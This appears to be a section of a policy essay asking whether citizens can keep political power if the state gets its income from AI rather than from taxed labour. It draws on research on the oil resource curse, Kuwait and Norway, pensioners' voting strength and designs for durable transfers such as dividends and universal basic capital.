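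Comparisons between countries can mislead if oil states differ from others in ways that researchers cannot measure. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2009) therefore compared countries with their own past. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they grew more dependent on resources. The version published in 2011 used data going back to 1800.

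Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed these data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democracy before the 1970s, but has strongly held it back since about 1980. They attribute the change to oil profits going to the state. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. During that decade, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

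Most of the years since 1800 also reveal little about oil. No country produced more than $100 worth per person, in 2007 prices, before 1918. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Andersen and Ross compared how often dictatorships became democracies:

| Period | Dictatorships that became democracies |
|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | Oil producers and other countries at almost the same rate |
| After 1980 | Other countries at more than twice the rate of oil producers |
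| After 1980, counting only producers of more than $500 per person | Other countries at five times the rate of oil producers |

They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for treating it as good news that most of 53 resource-rich countries had become more democratic. Countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy.

This result is fairly convincing, although researchers who split their data after seeing it can find a pattern that is only chance. The split matches a known event, and the result holds for any dividing year between 1982 and 1990. It also suggests that oil's political effect depends on who receives the money. Oil did little political harm while private companies kept the profit, but much more once the state kept it. This is another reason to worry about a government that owns the AI its income comes from.

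But these results are mainly about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes from later research that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Most rich ageing countries are already democracies, and for them the record is better. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, according to research by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*

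Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil for citizens' power over the state, because it would not run out and could do the work of guards. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and they still need people to pump it and guard the wells.

### Kuwait and Norway

Rulers with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received just over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI tokens, is therefore wrong to claim that most Omanis live in abject poverty.

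Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much rulers fear for their survival. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion and used welfare to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising. Rulers who no longer feared an uprising could withdraw the welfare they had granted to prevent one.

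Kuwaitis and Norwegians differ more in how much they can decide than in what they receive from the state. In the mid-1990s, fuel exports were worth 46% of GDP in Kuwait and 13% in Norway, according to Ross. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state. They have elected a parliament since 1963, but emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986. In 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their state salaries and benefits but lost their main means of controlling the government, which is close to relative disempowerment.

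About two thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, who do most of the work in private companies and homes. Under the sponsorship system, or *kafala*, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer. Workers who leave a job without permission risk deportation, so they can't easily escape an employer who withholds their wages or passport. Migrants cannot vote, and hardly any can become citizens.

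Kuwait's economy needs its migrant workers far more than it needs the work of most Kuwaitis, yet the migrants have much less power. Employers can replace them with other people from poorer countries, and they have no political rights. Citizenship has mattered more than work, since less useful citizens live well while being useful has not protected the migrants. This counts against a simple version of the pessimistic argument.

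But a government can also take citizenship away. Since 2024, Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. Where citizens share a fixed rent, each new one reduces everyone else's share. A country that lives on wages has a reason to welcome immigrants who work, because they pay tax, but one that lived on income from AI would have a reason to keep them out or to let them in without rights.

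Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that it had a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses Norway's oil fund as an example of how lasting institutions can turn concentrated rents into public wealth. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Drago and Laine's comparison of Norway with Congo can't prove that institutions made the difference, because the two countries differ in too many ways. A comparison of Norway with Kuwait has the same limitation.

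The Norwegian state has also continued to depend on its citizens. Oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, and most of the rest comes from a population that works and pays high taxes. Norway's history is good evidence that a democracy can receive a large rent and stay democratic, but there is no such evidence for a democracy whose citizens hardly work.

### Pensioners win without working

Pensioners are the best counterexample to the idea that people need economic power to have political power. They do little paid work, do not serve in armies, and could not threaten a government with a strike. Yet they defend their benefits more successfully than most groups, because there are many of them and they vote. In the 2024 American election, about three quarters of citizens over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25.

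Their share of the electorate will grow. Dependency ratios from the OECD imply that people over 65 will make up these shares of all adults aged 20 and over:

| | 2024 | 2054 | 2084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22% | 46% | 55% |
| Japan | 35% | 44% | 45% |
| Germany | 29% | 38% | 37% |
| United States | 24% | 30% | 35% |

If 75% of older Koreans and 60% of younger ones voted in 2054, people over 65 would cast just over half of all votes.

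The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which lends mainly to formerly communist countries, reported in 2025 that ageing populations and leaders favour protecting pensions and restricting migration. This makes reform harder, according to Allwork.Space's *Aging Workforces Are Becoming A Major Drag On Economic Growth* (2025). The average national leader is 60, which is 19 years older than the median adult. In autocracies the gap is 26 years, up from 19 in 1960. Leaders' ages are weaker evidence than votes that citizens who live on the state keep power over it, since an old autocrat does not depend on a state pension.

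When governments reform pensions, they usually spare people who have already retired. The American reform of 1983 raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but the increase began only in 2003 and ends in 2027. The Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that the reform combined tax increases with benefit cuts so that neither party could be blamed alone. In 2009, a few months before an election, Germany passed a law that prevents pensions from falling even if wages do.

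Votes could not protect pensioners when a state ran out of money. Greek pensioners could vote out their government, but they had no vote over the foreign lenders whose demands led Greece to cut existing pensions repeatedly after 2010.

The success of pensioners supports Goldstein and Salib, because it shows that people who produce little can use elections to secure a large share of a country's income. A pessimist can answer that pensioners have powerful allies in their children, who work and pay taxes, would otherwise have to support their parents directly, and hope to draw a pension themselves. Pensioners also vote in societies whose governments still need most of their people, so their success doesn't show whether the vote would last if a government needed almost nobody.

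### Why Roosevelt wanted workers to contribute

The way a government pays for pensions can also protect them. In 1941 an adviser told President Roosevelt that paying for Social Security with a payroll tax had been a mistake. Roosevelt agreed about the economics but said the contributions gave people "a legal, moral, and political right to collect their pensions", as the Institute for New Economic Thinking reports.

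In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can change them. Workers' moral and political claim to those benefits has been much stronger than their legal one. Almost everybody pays in and expects to collect, which is a large part of why the programme has lasted. The original law left out about half of all workers, including most farm labourers and domestic servants, and coverage widened only over time.

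If wages vanished, nobody could earn a pension by contributing part of their wages. A government could fund pensions with a consumption tax, and people might feel they had earned their pensions by paying the tax all their lives. But that belief is less convincing when the money they spend came from the state.

A claim could rest on citizenship or residence instead. New Zealand has paid a pension to nearly all older residents since the 1970s, funded from general taxes and without requiring a record of contributions. In 1991 the government announced a strict income test for the pension, then withdrew it after a public outcry. But it raised the pension age from 60 to 65 between 1992 and 2001, a much larger change than the American one, with far less time for people to prepare. The two cases fit Roosevelt's view that contributions make a pension harder to cut, though two countries are too few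 to prove it.

People could also claim a share of AI's profits because earlier generations built the economy and wrote the texts that made AI possible. There is no record of what each person contributed, so this argument would support equal payments better than it would support any particular amount.

### Which transfers would be hardest to take away?

Small risks add up for somebody who depends on a payment for life. If there is a 5% chance each year that the government abolishes it, the chance that it survives for 60 years is about 5%. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance is 55%. The design of a transfer can affect this risk considerably:

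| Design | What it takes to cut it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment set in the yearly budget | One vote or veto | It competes with all other spending every year |
| Formula in law, with an earmarked tax | A new law | Benefits may fall automatically if the tax brings in too little |
| Dividend in the constitution | An amendment, or a government that ignores the courts | It is hard to choose an amount that will suit later generations |
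| Shares owned by individuals | Seizing or heavily taxing private property | People can sell their shares, and children are born without any |

Alaska has two of these designs. Its constitution has protected the capital of the oil fund since 1976, and an amendment needs two thirds of both houses of the legislature and a majority of voters. Politicians therefore cannot spend the capital, but they have cut the dividend, which depends on the yearly budget.

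An earmarked tax protects a benefit from other demands on the budget, but it also limits the benefit to what the tax collects. If Congress does nothing, Social Security benefits will automatically fall by about a sixth in 2034. If the wage base shrank, the payroll tax that Roosevelt used to protect Social Security would gradually become a reason to cut it. An earmarked tax on consumption or AI profits would avoid this as long as its base kept growing.

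Individual ownership seems safest, because owners can go to court and their income does not require a new decision every year. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes Le Grand's proposal for "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen an equity stake. Broad ownership would also partly address the intelligence curse, since a government that taxed capital would then depend on millions of owners instead of a few.

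Even so, governments have taken over private pension savings. Argentina nationalised its private pension funds in 2008. Hungary took over most people's pension savings from 2010, and Poland transferred about half of its pension funds' assets to the state in 2014. All three governments were under financial pressure, and they offered people state pensions in return. The state had created and supervised these pension schemes, which made them easier to take over than private houses or businesses would have been.

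People may also sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many poor people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who became very rich. A ban on selling would prevent this, but someone would then have to manage the shares for them, and that manager would hold much of the power.

Timing matters for all these designs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for the whole transition, from an economy that AI has barely changed to one in which it does all essential production, research and decision-making. If people lose bargaining power during this transition, they have to secure their claims near the beginning. *Position* makes the same argument for taxing AI early. But a constitutional dividend or a share certificate is worth something only while courts can make the government obey, which again depends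 on who controls the police and the army.

### Old against young, and citizens against owners

Automation could ease the conflict between generations, because a tax on AI profits or on consumption would take less from young workers than a payroll tax does. But it could create a new conflict over how to share the transfers. Suppose 60 pensioners and 100 younger adults share 80 units of transfers equally, so each person gets 0.5. If revenue falls by 10%, 72 units remain. If the pensioners use their votes to keep their full 0.5 each, they take 30 units, and the younger adults get 0.42 each, a cut of 16%.

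Many people would think pensioners had a better claim than young people who had never had a chance to work, because pensioners once worked and contributed. The EBRD's chief economist, Beata Javorcik, already wants governments to tell younger voters more about ageing, because those voters will bear the cost of pay-as-you-go pensions.

Retired people would not always side with others who lived on transfers. Many own shares through pension funds, so a heavy tax on AI companies would reduce their savings. A retired person with a large fund might vote with the companies' owners, while one with only a state pension might vote with the unemployed.

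Goldstein and Salib expect citizens to win a conflict with the owners of AI. If a single private company owned all the AI, a majority could easily vote to expropriate it or regulate it heavily. This would slow growth, but most voters would still gain. Goldstein and Salib note that democracies have long taxed their highest earners at high rates.

Carvalho doubts that voters would have the upper hand. If hospitals, banks and the army all depended on a few AI companies, those companies could in effect go on strike against a whole country by withdrawing their services. Governments might also protect these companies for national security reasons. Dorrell points to a less obvious danger, that a state funded by a few large companies may come to serve their interests even if elections continue as before.

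Voters have the least power over owners who live abroad. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreign owners of AI reinvest their profits in the country where they earn them and gradually acquire its capital. In the earlier example, a country pays foreign AI companies 3% of its GDP a year, half of which is profit. Suppose GDP does not grow and all the capital in the country is worth three times GDP. If the owners use their profits to buy that capital and reinvest a yearly return of 4%, they own 28% of it after 30 years and all of it after 56. In the simulation, taxing foreign owners' profits helps mainly by slowing the takeover, and less by raising revenue.
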